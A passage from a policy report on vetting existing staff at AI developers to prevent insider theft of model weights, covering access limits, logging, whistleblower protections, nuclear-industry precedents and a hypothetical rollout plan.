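Staff who stay can also do less work. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, spent six years investigating grant holders' undisclosed foreign ties. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* reports that scientists who had previously worked with colleagues in China published less in the life sciences afterwards. Of 12 scientists the researchers interviewed, two had lost NIH funding for several years, and most said the investigations had harmed their research. According to the commentary *Pandora's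 Box*, the agency's director, Monica Bertagnolli, later acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian colleagues and promised to work to repair relations.

The China Initiative could put people in prison, and the NIH could end a laboratory's funding. The consequences of an employer's questionnaire are less severe, but employees may not distinguish it from a government investigation if they think their answers could reach the government. That is a real possibility under the partnerships the White House proposed in June 2026.

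### The export-control letter of June 2026

On Friday 12 June, a week after that proposal, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement was much blunter than vetting, and Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that it also covered transfers inside the United States. An official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

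Fortune (2026) reported that the order applied to foreign nationals in the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic read it the same way in a statement that appears in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Just Security describes the people covered as "foreign persons", a term that normally excludes permanent residents in export law, so it is unclear how many employees the order affected.

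Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from all of them and cut off its foreign employees' access. It complained that the government had not specified its security concern. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said the process should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the letter.

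Employees lost access because of their citizenship, regardless of their conduct, and had no way to respond to the decision. If unfair treatment drives AI researchers to leave, this decision was likely to drive some out.

There is no public evidence that anyone resigned. Just Security, relaying a report by The Information, describes renewed industry concern about a crackdown on foreign talent. Officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees from the most advanced models, but industry opposition kept the idea out of an executive order. Nobody seems to have published a count of departures or a survey of affected employees.

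The lack of reported resignations shows little about how staff would react to a lasting programme. Eighteen days is less time than most engineers need to find a new job, and those on work visas need a new employer willing to sponsor them. Anthropic had also objected in public, so its staff could blame the government, but employees will blame a developer that vets them itself.

### Critics and whistleblowers

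Some employees will fear that the company will use vetting to get rid of its critics. They have reason to, because a whistleblower and a thief can leave similar records. Both may complain about the company, then open files outside their usual work, copy documents and talk to outsiders.

Treating grievance as a warning sign makes the problem worse. Under the assumptions in Moore and colleagues' simulation, 998 out of every 1,000 disgruntled employees would not attack anyone in a given year. A company that flagged disgruntled employees would investigate all 998, along with many of its internal critics.

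Employees who criticize a company can also be right about its security, and frightening them into silence would make the company easier to steal from. AsiaOne reported after Abdulrahman Alfozan's arrest that OpenAI employees had warned about security lapses for years.

A 2012 presidential directive bars federal officials from using security clearance decisions to punish employees who report wrongdoing through approved channels. Employees can ask an inspector general to look into the decision, and can then request a review by a panel of inspectors general. An AI developer would have to create its own equivalent of these protections.

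California law bars the developer from retaliating against staff who report a suspected breach of the law to a government agency or a manager. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a decision against them, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision anyway. That would be hard for a company that withdrew an engineer's access a month after a complaint and had no written criteria for doing so. Federal trade secret law also protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation.

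These laws mainly protect reports of illegal conduct. An engineer who publicly calls a lawful product launch reckless may have much less protection. The company would have to provide that protection itself, by stating in its vetting rules that criticism and safety complaints are not grounds for limiting access.

A written promise will not persuade everyone, so it also matters who makes the decision. A manager whom an employee has complained about should have no part in that employee's case. If an employee has recently raised a concern, a reviewer outside the security team could check the evidence before the company restricts that employee's access. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* also recommends offering confidential grievance procedures and having investigators look for evidence both for and against their suspicions.

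The company can't exempt whistleblowers from vetting, because an agent who felt at risk would then file a complaint to stop the investigation. The safer rule is that a complaint can't start or end an investigation.

Deciding what to ask about outside contacts is harder. Asking employees to list every conversation with a journalist or regulator would expose whistleblowers, but intelligence officers sometimes pose as journalists. A developer could ask about payments, gifts and requests for confidential information from anyone outside the company, and expressly exclude lawful reports to the authorities. The developer would miss some approaches by intelligence officers, but keeping employees willing to speak up is probably worth that risk.

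### A break-even sum

A developer can compare the cost of losing staff with the value of preventing a theft. If *n* extra people leave, each departure costs *c*, and the programme lowers the yearly chance of a major theft by *d*, it breaks even in its first year when a theft would cost:

*nc* / *d*

Every input in the table is an assumption, including a cost of $3 million for each departure.

| Extra departures | Cost of departures | Cut in the yearly chance of a major theft | Break-even cost of a theft |
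|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $300 million | 1 percentage point | $30 billion |
| 15 | $45 million | 0.6 points | $7.5 billion |
| 100 | $300 million | 0.1 points | $300 billion |
| 15 | $45 million | 0.1 points | $45 billion |

The first two rows could represent a programme that vets everyone and a narrower one that vets only staff with access to the weights. If a theft would cost $40 billion, the broad programme gains $100 million after costs and the narrow one $195 million. Extending the checks to everyone costs another $255 million in departures and lowers the chance of theft by only 0.4 percentage points more, so it is worthwhile only if a theft would cost more than about $64 billion.

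The last two rows show how much the result depends on the cut in the chance of theft, which is also the hardest input to estimate. If a check catches 30% of agents and the company stops everyone it catches, the yearly chance of a major theft by existing staff must start at about 3.3% for the check to cut it by one point. If that chance starts at 1%, the check would cut it by only 0.3 points.

The programme is easier to justify over a longer period. The calculation compares a single wave of departures with one year of protection. If staff leave only once but the protection lasts three years, the break-even figures in the first two rows fall to $10 billion and $2.5 billion.

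The $3 million estimate is no more certain. It has to cover recruitment, a replacement's signing bonus and months of delayed work. Fry and Glennon note that leading AI scientists negotiate pay comparable to that of elite athletes, so losing one of them could cost far more, while losing an office manager would cost far less. The people who leave may also be disproportionately valuable, since those with the best outside offers can leave most easily.

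### Knowledge, resentment and public harm

Even if departing researchers hand over no trade secrets, they remember which experiments failed and which approaches worked. A rival that learns from them could save months by not repeating the failed experiments.

Suppose, as a fairly mild assumption, that one leaver in 100 gives a rival knowledge that costs the developer 0.5% as much as a major theft would. With 100 departures, the expected loss cancels half of the one-point benefit, and the break-even cost doubles from $30 billion to $60 billion. With 15 departures, it rises only from $7.5 billion to about $8.6 billion. The risk of losing knowledge counts much more heavily against a programme that drives many people away.

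The harm from a departure also depends on where the researcher goes. If a researcher moves to another American developer, the first company loses an advantage but a foreign government gains nothing directly. If the researcher goes to a laboratory in China, the vetting programme may have helped cause the kind of transfer it was meant to prevent.

The calculation also leaves out the effect on people who stay. If resentment led some of them to steal or leak, the net reduction in risk would be smaller. If a programme cut the chance of theft by one percentage point through detection and deterrence but added 0.2 points through grievance, a theft would have to cost $37.5 billion, instead of $30 billion, for the programme to break even. Early help for employees in debt would lower that figure, as would the departure of any agents.

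If a hostile government used weights stolen from a developer to attack hospitals or power grids, most of the harm would fall on people with no connection to the company. A developer that counted only its own losses could therefore reasonably reject a vetting programme that the public would want it to run. This is an argument for the government to help pay for the programme.

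## Limiting access while vetting is unfinished

Vetting hundreds or thousands of existing employees takes months, and they have to keep working. Provisional access lets them work under extra safeguards until their vetting is finished. The safeguards limit how much any one employee can take, so they help even when the company doesn't know who the agent is. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that after the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, who is awaiting trial, researchers argued that AI companies need tighter controls on what their employees can reach.

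These safeguards can't recover anything an agent has already copied or memorised. An agent whose job requires access will keep it, at least until vetting finds a problem.

### Listing who can reach what

A company first needs to list who can access its model weights, source code and research plans. Each should have its own list because they are vulnerable in different ways. A thief has to move a very large file to steal the weights, but can read a research plan once and remember the main idea.

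Each list should show whether a person can read, copy or change the material, or give others access to it. An administrator who has never opened the weights still belongs on the list if they could grant themselves permission. Automated accounts and AI agents should be listed too. The company should also check that its internal AI tools show employees only material those employees could open themselves.

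An access list does not stop anyone by itself, but it makes a later investigation possible. Such a list helped the CIA find Aldrich Ames, but the FBI could not draw one up for its own losses in 1986. Drawing up the lists takes some staff time but does not slow anyone else's work. A foreign intelligence service could use the lists to choose whom to approach, so few people should see them.

### Removing access nobody uses

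Many people on the lists will have permissions left over from old projects. Removing these is the least disruptive way to reduce the risk, since most of the people affected won't notice.

Suppose, for illustration, that 300 employees can reach the weights but only 120 have done so in the past three months. If the company removes access for the other 180, and one of the 300 is an agent who is equally likely to be any of them, there is a 60% chance that the agent loses access. At ten investigations a week, the company could then finish its urgent vetting, of the 120 who still have access, in 12 weeks instead of the 30 needed for all 300.

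The 60% figure is probably too high for an agent who has already started stealing, because that person will have used their access recently. Removing unused permissions works better against a planted agent who is waiting for instructions, or an employee who is recruited later. It also reduces what a volunteer can take on impulse after a bad week.

Removing permissions causes problems when someone needs one again, perhaps to repair a system at night. A company can reduce these problems by restoring access quickly when the employee gives a reason, and letting it expire after a few days. If restoring access takes a week, managers will ask for permissions their teams don't need, and the lists of permissions will soon be as long as before.

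### Compartments and OpenAI's shared code

Compartments give employees access only to the projects they work on. They would hinder a planted agent who took an ordinary job to look around, and a recruit whose handler asks about another team's work. They do much less against someone who works on the targeted project.

OpenAI's code shows how difficult it is to introduce access limits late. Reuters reported in November 2026 (carried by AsiaOne) that the company had kept most of its code in a single shared repository. Five people familiar with its practices said that anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on the code-sharing service GitHub and the messaging system Slack. A former engineer had publicly described the "giant monorepo" the year before,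 in an account summarised by Willison (2025).

The repository's size may once have given it some protection, because an outsider would have struggled to find anything in it. But AI agents can now search that much material, as AsiaOne points out, so a company can no longer rely on disorder to hide its secrets.

OpenAI disputes that its secrets were left unprotected. It told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository lacks the model weights and some of its code. One of the five sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. The two accounts are mostly compatible, since the employees' complaints go back to before ChatGPT's launch in 2022 and OpenAI was describing its current arrangements. Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026) notes that the testimony can't establish how serious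 any weaknesses are today, and that nobody has shown they caused a leak.

Compartments also depend on the security of the software that connects them. Three sources told Reuters that researchers had changed internal model-testing tools without regular security reviews, which could have created weaknesses. OpenAI says it now reviews these tools periodically.

Limiting access takes engineers away from building products. In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior OpenAI executive, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improving its security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) gives what seems to be the company's own account of the same episode, in which 25% of its "product engineers" joined a security sprint to find and fix weaknesses. A sprint is normally temporary,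 and fixing software flaws is different from restricting colleagues' access, so the figure doesn't measure the work of limiting access alone. It suggests how much work a company can face when it tightens security after years of rapid growth.

Some former employees doubt that AI companies will accept such slowdowns for long. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, responded to the employees' criticisms by saying that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and governments, and that its recent actions show the programme is working.

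Limiting access can also hinder research. EconoTimes, citing Reuters, reports that the companies' fairly open practices help them recruit and encourage creative work. A researcher who can't see a neighbouring team's failed experiment may repeat it. This is a good reason to restrict only the few projects that a rival would most want and leave ordinary code open to the engineers who maintain it.

Executives, security staff and the engineers who run shared systems need to work across many projects, and many of them will be early hires. A company should vet these people first, because separating projects into compartments does little to limit their access.

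### Two people for critical operations

Under dual authorisation, a second person must approve an operation before it can go ahead. Anthropic already requires this for access to its weights. Other suitable operations include moving weights to a new system, changing who has access and switching off a log.

The rule works best against volunteers, who usually act alone. It also hinders a planted agent or a recruit, unless a second agent is able to approve the request. If 120 people can approve requests, two of them are agents, and the system picks the approver at random, one agent's request has less than a 1% chance of reaching the other. If employees can choose their own approver, the protection is weaker, even against a lone agent, who can pick a trusting friend or a subordinate.

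At the start of a late vetting programme, both people in a two-person approval are unvetted. The company can vet a small group of approvers in the first weeks and then pair each of them with colleagues whose checks are unfinished.

Waiting for approval slows work down. If a team makes 40 requests a week and waits half an hour for each, it waits 20 hours a week in total, although its members can do other things in that time. The larger problem is that someone who approves dozens of routine requests a day will stop reading them closely, so the rule should cover only operations rare enough for the approver to ask what each one is for. Even a careful approver will let through a request that an agent has a legitimate reason to make.

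### Logging and reviewing use

Access logs record who opened or copied what. Logging hardly slows anyone down, but someone has to read the logs. Most unusual entries will have innocent explanations, such as an engineer opening another team's files to fix a fault or help a friend.

Logs are most useful against an insider whose activity doesn't fit their job, as in the Twitter case, and less useful against someone who copies only what they use every day. A reviewer may not notice that copying until the material is gone.

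The engineers who maintain a system should not be able to alter the only record of their own actions. Sending a second copy of the record to a store run by another team solves most of this problem. Telling employees that the company reviews access to the weights would also help, since a review can't deter people who don't know about it. The company can do this without disclosing what triggers an alert.

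### Separate systems and closed rooms

The strongest version of these limits moves the most sensitive work to a separate network and separate rooms. *Security Architecture Overview*, part of the SL5 Task Force's draft standard, describes a network with no connection to the outside world. It contains "weight enclaves", smaller isolated systems for any work that uses the weights directly. Only software that the company has tested and digitally signed can run in the enclaves. Researchers can do other work on the wider internal network.

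Each enclave has to be in a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Anything larger than the limit allows must travel on encrypted drives. This would make it very hard for a thief to send the weights out over the network, whether the thief was a planted agent, a recruit or a volunteer. But *Security Architecture Overview* concedes that these rules may make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites. It suggests, speculatively, that the sites could instead exchange training updates once a day on physical media.

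The rooms follow standards that the US government uses for classified work, with entrances designed to stop one person from slipping in behind another. Only employees at the draft's highest sensitivity level can enter unescorted, and nobody may work there alone. An unvetted engineer could therefore keep working with an escort, but the number of escorts limits how many unvetted employees can be inside at once. If a company has vetted 20 people and each can escort one colleague, the limit is 20, and the escorts will get less of their own work done.

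The draft sets requirements rather than describing what developers have built. Some of the hardware protections it requires go beyond what current AI chips offer and will take chipmakers years to develop. A company that wants to limit access while it vets existing staff will have to start with something simpler.

OpenAI and Meta have taken some of the simpler steps. Constantin, relaying the Financial Times' reporting from November 2026, describes turnstiles and "tented spaces" that close off parts of OpenAI's offices. The company also keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

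Meta's rule for vice-presidents is sensible because it bases access on work rather than rank. It protects the laboratory from Meta's other employees, but not from an agent who works in the laboratory. OpenAI told the newspaper that it takes the protection of its technology, data and people "seriously and as a matter of national importance". Anthropic said that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring.

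Closed rooms do little to stop employees from sharing what they remember. An employee can leave the building carrying nothing and still explain a training method to someone that evening.

### Searching old access records

New restrictions protect the company only from the day they start. To learn what happened earlier, the company has to search its existing records for copying that no project explains, or for outside contacts that employees should have reported.

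The first step is to stop deleting old logs automatically, ideally before the company announces its vetting programme. Many systems delete records on a fixed schedule, so a week's delay can mean losing a week of evidence. In 2021 the White House budget office told federal agencies to keep most logs for 30 months, the first 12 in storage that investigators can search quickly. Private companies choose how long to keep logs unless a contract or regulation sets the period, and European privacy law discourages them from keeping personal data indefinitely.

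Known cases show why it matters how long a company keeps its logs. Linwei Ding had been uploading files for about 19 months when Google noticed, so a company that kept logs for only 12 months would have lost the records of about the first seven. Even 30 months of logs would not have included Ahmad Abouammo's first known look-up at Twitter, which came almost four years before the FBI interviewed him.

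Some records last much longer but show less. A code repository usually keeps a permanent history of who changed each file, but not of who read it. For an employee who joined in 2019, a search in late 2026 may therefore cover a year or two of reading and copying in detail and almost nothing before that, so an empty result is weak evidence that the employee took nothing.

A small team should carry out the search, and no member should review their own access or their manager's. The company's lawyers should set the scope in advance, since employees have privacy rights and some results may end up in court. An outside forensic firm can help if the company has few people who are independent of the systems under review, but its analysts would also need vetting, as would other outside specialists. OpenAI announced in November that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would use its models to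 test its defences, and anyone with authorised access for such a project becomes an insider while it lasts.

The team should begin with the assets that would do the most damage if stolen and look at everyone who used them. If it begins with employees who seem suspicious, it will mostly learn more about people whom colleagues already dislike or who have family in China. When an entry looks odd, a reviewer can check it against project records and then ask the employee to explain it, unless there are signs that material has left the company.

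### When to call law enforcement

The company should handle an unexplained file access itself, because there is usually an ordinary explanation and an accusation of spying can ruin an innocent person's career. If it finds evidence that restricted material has gone to an outsider, or that a foreign government is involved, it should call the FBI before questioning the employee. Investigators can obtain bank and travel records that the company can't, and they can stop someone from leaving the country.

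The timing of a confrontation can decide whether a suspect escapes. Ali Alzabarah left the country the day after Twitter confronted him. OpenAI instead put a camera in the bugged conference room, and the FBI made an arrest within days.

Waiting also has risks, because an agent who keeps access during an investigation may use it. If the weights are in danger, the company should cut off access at once, even if that alerts the employee and some evidence is lost, because losing the model would be worse. In less urgent cases, the company and the investigators can agree on when to act, which is easier if the security chief made contact with the local FBI office before any theft began.

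Companies may not get much help in return. *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that military investigators say they are helping firms guard against foreign spies, but some executives complain that the help is often one-sided. The Trump administration has also disbanded a strike force that the Justice and Commerce departments had used against technology theft, according to *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (IANS, 2026), which cites The New York Times. The FBI still investigates these crimes, but a company may have to do more of the early work itself.

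### The growth in counterintelligence hiring

AI developers are hiring people to do that work. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence functions in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November. OpenAI's hires rose from nine in 2025 to 22 in 2026. Reuters compiled the figures from Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm.

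The numbers cover new hires, not the size of the teams. The category also seems broad, so some of these employees may spend their time watching for outside hackers. Both companies have expanded this work, but the numbers don't show how many people are checking existing staff.

Most of the salaries are between $200,000 and $500,000, so Anthropic's 33 hires in 2026 would cost roughly $7 million to $17 million a year. If each departure costs $3 million, that is about as much as losing two to six researchers, so money is unlikely to hold a large developer back. Finding the people may be harder. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security firm, told Reuters that demand exceeds the supply of people with relevant experience.

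Some of their work will concern executives, who have wide access and whom junior staff are reluctant to question. Ma reports that Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, advises companies to teach executives to recognise manipulation and to give others a way to intervene when an executive won't listen. Manipulation may begin with a business introduction or on a dating app, and by the time a security officer raises concerns, the executive may be too attached to the manipulator to listen.

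Counterintelligence staff, including those who once held government clearances, need vetting before they review anyone else, because they will see access lists, logs and the names of people under investigation. Aldrich Ames was running a counterintelligence branch in the CIA's Soviet division when he began selling secrets to Moscow.

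## Choosing a rule for existing staff and carrying it out

Extra safeguards give a developer time, but the developer still has to decide which existing staff to vet and by when. It could exempt them permanently or until a fixed date, vet them when they change roles, vet everyone in order of access, or create a new restricted area that they must apply to enter.

The table shows how each rule would affect a top access tier of 300 unvetted people. It assumes that a tenth of them leave each year, that 15% of those who stay move to a new role, and that a company vetting in order of access finishes this tier within a year.

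| Rule | Unvetted after one year | Unvetted after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent exemption | 270 | 243 |
| Exemption until a fixed date two years away | 270 | None |
| Vetting on a change of role | 230 | 176 |
| Vetting in order of access | None | None |
| New restricted area | None inside it | None inside it |

Permanent exemption is the cheapest rule, and it respects the terms on which existing staff were hired. It can be sensible for staff without sensitive access, provided the exemption ends if they gain it. It is a poor rule for the top tier, where 243 people who can copy or change the model weights would still be unvetted after two years.

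A fixed date two years away gives the company time to recruit interviewers and employees time to put their affairs in order, but it gives any undercover agent on the staff that time too. Such deadlines also tend to slip, as did the deadline for US agencies to enroll public trust staff in continuous vetting.

Employees who ask for a new role are in much the same position as job applicants, so vetting them at that point upsets few people. SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* treats such checks only as a supplement to regular ones. A company that vetted employees only when they changed roles would miss everyone who kept the same role, and an agent who already had access to the weights could avoid vetting by turning down a promotion.

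Vetting staff in order of access means interviewers start with the people whose theft would do the most harm. This fails if the company ranks people by job title and overlooks an administrator who can grant themselves access. It also fails if the company feels safer after finishing the first group and stops.

With a restricted area, employees keep the access they have, and only those who want to work on the newest models have to accept vetting. Meta's closed building for its Superintelligence Lab shows that a large company can separate such work, although approval to visit a building is not the same as vetting. A restricted area does not protect weights that remain outside it. If all the important work moves inside, employees who refuse vetting will have little left to do, so vetting will not really be voluntary.

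A developer can combine these rules. The most workable combination is probably to vet the top tier first, set fixed dates for everyone else, and check anyone who moves to a more sensitive role. A restricted area for the next model would add protection if the company can afford to build one.

### How nuclear regulators treated approved staff

Companies run most American nuclear plants and vet their own workers under rules from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), so they are a closer model for an AI developer than a government agency is.

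In 1989 an industry council proposed that a new vetting rule for nuclear power plants exempt anyone who held valid access when the rule took effect or had held it in the previous 365 days. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found this too generous because, according to its *Access Authorization Program for Nuclear Power Plants*, it could have exempted people who had neither been completely screened nor been observed at work for a reasonable period. The final rule exempted only people who had at least 180 days of uninterrupted access on 25 April 1991, the day it was published.

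According to the text reproduced by Chan Robles, an online law library, these workers "need not be further evaluated". They were still subject to behavioural observation, meaning that plants watched for worrying changes in how they acted. The 180 days were counted back from the rule's publication, so a plant could not rush to approve more people after reading it.

An AI developer that copied the 180-day test would exempt most of its staff. Linwei Ding would easily have qualified for the exemption before he took anything from Google.

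The 1991 exemption did not last. After the attacks of September 2001, the regulator reviewed its security programmes and issued orders tightening control over who could enter plants (NRC, *Access Authorization*). These orders led to "more thorough employee background investigations" (Federal Register, 2009). The current rule makes no exception for long service in its conditions for getting or keeping access (eCFR, *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*). Anyone exempted in 1991 who still works at a plant needs the same credit and criminal rechecks as everyone else.

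Research reactors, many of them at universities, introduced background checks voluntarily between 2002 and 2004. Some used FBI fingerprint checks, while others relied on state or local police (Federal Register, 2012). Federal rules later required the FBI check. Under the text published by FindLaw, people who had valid access on 7 November 2012 did not need the check until their authorisation expired, ended or came up for renewal. This spreads the work over several years without permanently exempting anyone. But it depends on authorisations that expire, so a developer whose permissions have no end date would have to add one first.

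The "Grandfathering" clause in Oregon's rule on radioactive materials lets people approved under earlier fingerprint orders keep their access without a further investigation, but they must undergo later reinvestigations (Public.Law, *Background Investigations and Access Control Program*).

*Relief from fingerprinting, identification, and criminal history records checks*, a federal rule on FindLaw, lists earlier checks that can exempt someone from a new one before they work with radioactive material. One is the government's risk assessment for people who handle certain pathogens and toxins. An AI developer could give similar credit to an employee with a current government clearance, and ask only about what the clearance investigation did not cover.

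These clauses all favour people whom an employer or regulator had already approved for access. Most of an AI developer's existing staff have only passed a job interview. The clauses are therefore a good precedent for recognising earlier vetting, but a weak one for accepting years of service instead of vetting.

### Ranking roles and publishing the criteria

The developer should rank roles by the harm their permissions allow, using its access lists instead of job titles. The nuclear rule covers anyone who could endanger a plant electronically, even from another site, as well as guards and the officials who decide who gets access. At an AI developer, the top tier would include a cloud administrator who has never trained a model.

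The developer vets its vetting team first. Under the nuclear rule, anyone who collects or can see the personal information used to make an access decision must have passed a check. An outside firm could vet the developer's interviewers and adjudicators, since they can't credibly vet each other.

Next, the developer publishes its criteria. They should state which facts raise a concern and which ease it, who decides, what the possible outcomes are, who will see employees' answers and how long the developer will keep them. Just Security argues that the outcome should be based on a person's contacts and conduct, and the developer should commit to that in the criteria.

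An agent will also read the criteria and may prepare answers. The US government accepts this risk by publishing its own guidelines. The company can still keep its methods secret, such as which foreign registers it searches and what activity in its logs triggers an alert.

### Notice and the declaration period

The notice should explain why the company is vetting people now and in what order, and say that executives will go through the same process.

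Employees then get a set period, perhaps four weeks, to declare anything they left out or got wrong. Someone might admit to an unfinished degree, a paid advisory role or a company registered in a cousin's name. The employer promises no automatic penalty for the omission or error, but it may still act on the underlying fact, and it can't protect anyone from prosecution.

The declaration period has to close before the checks start, or the company can't tell what people volunteered from what it would have found anyway. The period is useful partly because many honest people, like the scientists in Xie and colleagues' survey, are afraid of making mistakes on forms. It also makes later concealment easier to judge. An employee who hid a second job from a start-up in 2021 may never have known that it mattered, but one who hides it again after being clearly invited to declare it has chosen to conceal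 it.

A declaration can also mislead. A careful agent might admit to a small consulting contract to explain payments from a larger arrangement. Ana Montes kept her access after admitting an old lie. The company should verify what people declare as carefully as anything it finds for itself.

Some employees will use their declarations to ask for help. One might report that officials abroad have been questioning their parents about the employee's job, which is the kind of warning the company needs. Declarations should go to the vetting team, not to managers, and the team should be able to offer legal advice or a temporary change of duties within days.

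### Checks and interviews

Records come before interviews, so that the interviewer can ask about anything that doesn't fit, as Ames's polygraph examiner could not.

Several practical details of the nuclear rule are worth copying. If a former employer does not reply within three business days, the plant records this and confirms the job through another source. Close relatives and members of the household can't act as references. The information a plant collects is valid for an access decision for only 30 days, so the plant can't order everyone's records at the start and spend a year working through them. A developer should also find some references itself, which Robert Hanssen's investigators mostly failed to do.

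Everyone in a tier should get the same core questions, mostly about the years since they joined: outside work, new foreign contacts, gifts, travel and requests for information. The interviewer then raises any discrepancy and gives the employee time to find documents. Afterwards the employee reads the written record and can correct it. Nuclear workers also have this right. Someone other than the interviewer makes the decision.

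### Four possible decisions

The adjudicator can let the person keep their access, let them keep it with conditions, move them to other work, or recommend dismissal. The table applies these options to invented cases.

| What the company finds | Decision |
|---|---|
| The employee's name matches a director of a foreign military supplier, but documents show it is someone else | Keeps access |
| The employee declared a small software firm abroad and is willing to close it | Keeps access on condition of sending proof of closure within 60 days |
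| Foreign officials are pressing the employee's family for information about the company | Moves away from the weights at the same pay, with help and a review after six months |
| The employee took money from a rival for internal documents and denied it, and the company has the emails | Dismissal |

A condition should have an end date and be something the company can check. "Be careful about foreign contacts" has no end date and is too vague to check. The company should also be ready to lift a condition once the employee has met it, or it will gradually build up a group of employees who are permanently under suspicion.

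Moving someone to another job works only if the new job has less access. Taking away a researcher's access to the model weights is no use if they keep an administrator's account. Pay and rank should stay the same, since the person may have done nothing wrong. The Foreign Office's transfers in the 1950s show that people moved this way do not always resign.

Dismissal should require proof of serious dishonesty or a serious breach of the rules. Debt, family abroad or an awkward interview are not enough.

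### When suspicion remains without proof

Suppose an engineer in the top tier received $60,000 over two years from a consultancy that no longer exists. She says she wrote reports on the chip market and never learned who the client was. Her access logs look normal. Intelligence services sometimes pay experts through firms like this, but so do ordinary investors, and nobody can now find out who was paying her.

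The company should decide about an employee's access separately from her job. A 5% chance that she is an agent may be too high for someone who can copy the weights, but dismissing her would be indefensible when there is a 95% chance that she is innocent.

Nuclear plants can handle such cases through administrative withdrawal. An official who has reason to doubt a worker can suspend their access while the plant investigates, without making a finding against them. The worker generally doesn't have to disclose the suspension when later applying for access at another plant, unless it is still in force or led to a denial. A developer could pause the engineer's access on similar terms, with full pay and no announcement to her team.

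The pause needs a time limit, such as six weeks, and a named investigator with a deputy, so that the inquiry doesn't stall as the CIA's inquiry into Ames's money did. At the start, the investigator should write down which facts are unexplained and what evidence would settle each one. Without that list, the investigator tends to start examining the engineer's personality instead.

If a specific and serious fact about an employee is still unexplained after six weeks, the developer should move her to work without access to the model weights and review the case after a year, or sooner if new evidence appears. If only a colleague's hunch remains, the developer should restore her access in full. The first rule follows the American government's practice of resolving doubts about a clearance in favour of security, but a developer should apply it only to the top tier, where the possible harm is greatest.

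Moving the employee has two serious drawbacks. If she is an agent, she stays in the building, and if she is innocent, she may lose the work she is best at. But if the company dismissed her, she would keep what she already knows, and the company could no longer notice anything further. The harm to innocent people is a reason to keep such cases few and to have somebody independent review each one.

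### Appeals and repeat checks

A nuclear plant that denies someone access must tell them why, let them add information, and provide an impartial internal review. The worker has no access in the meantime. The industry's 1989 proposal reserved this review for the plants' permanent employees, but the NRC extended it to contractors and temporary staff whose jobs were affected. AI developers that rely on contractors should offer them this kind of review too.

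A developer's appeal panel might have a senior engineer from another team, a lawyer and an outside member, none of whom took part in the original decision. The panel needs the power to overturn that decision and about four weeks to rule, during which the employee stays on full pay.

Checks have to continue after the first round. Nuclear plants repeat credit and criminal checks at least every five years, or every three for people in critical jobs such as network administrators, security managers and officials who grant access. The 13-month interval in the SL5 draft is a better fit for an AI developer's top tier.

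Between checks, each nuclear worker's supervisor reviews them once a year, and must interview them if the supervisor has not had enough contact with them to form an informed opinion. This would help at a fast-growing company where managers barely know their teams. A manager must also re-approve the list of people with access to each vital area at least every 31 days, so that people don't keep access they no longer need.

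### A worked rollout for 5,000 people

A hypothetical developer has 5,000 existing staff and has never vetted any of them. It puts 300 in the top tier, 1,200 who can see sensitive code or research in the middle tier, and the other 3,500 in the lowest. Its 12 interviewers can each spend 25 hours a week on cases, or 300 hours a week in total. Separate staff vet new hires. All figures here and in the table are assumptions.

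| | Top tier | Middle tier | Lowest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 300 | 1,200 | 3,500 |
| Routine hours per person | 10 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Share needing follow-up questions | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Hours for each follow-up | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Share still flagged afterwards | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Hours for each full inquiry | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Total interviewer hours | 3,540 | 6,360 | 3,150 |
| Weeks in which checks run | 13–24 | 24–45 | 46–56 |

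In the top tier, the ten routine hours cover a two-hour interview with two interviewers, two references at an hour each, and four hours of preparation and writing up. People in the middle tier have a one-hour interview with one interviewer. In the lowest tier, an interviewer spends half an hour per person checking a short form and basic records, and interviews only those whose answers need explaining.

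The company spends the first six weeks preserving logs, listing access, ranking roles and writing criteria, while an outside firm vets the interviewers and adjudicators. It notifies staff in weeks 7 and 8 and collects their declarations in weeks 9 to 12. If 5% of staff declare something, the team receives 250 declarations, 15 of them from the top tier. The follow-up hours in the table include the time spent on these declarations.

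Checks on the top tier begin in week 13 and cover about 25 people a week. About 60 people need follow-up questions, and six are still flagged afterwards. Under the earlier assumptions, there is a 30% chance that a lone agent in this tier is among the six.

Each full inquiry takes up to six weeks, so the last one in the top tier ends in week 30. Suppose the employer clears three of the six people, lets one keep access with conditions, moves one and dismisses one. The two who lose their access can appeal.

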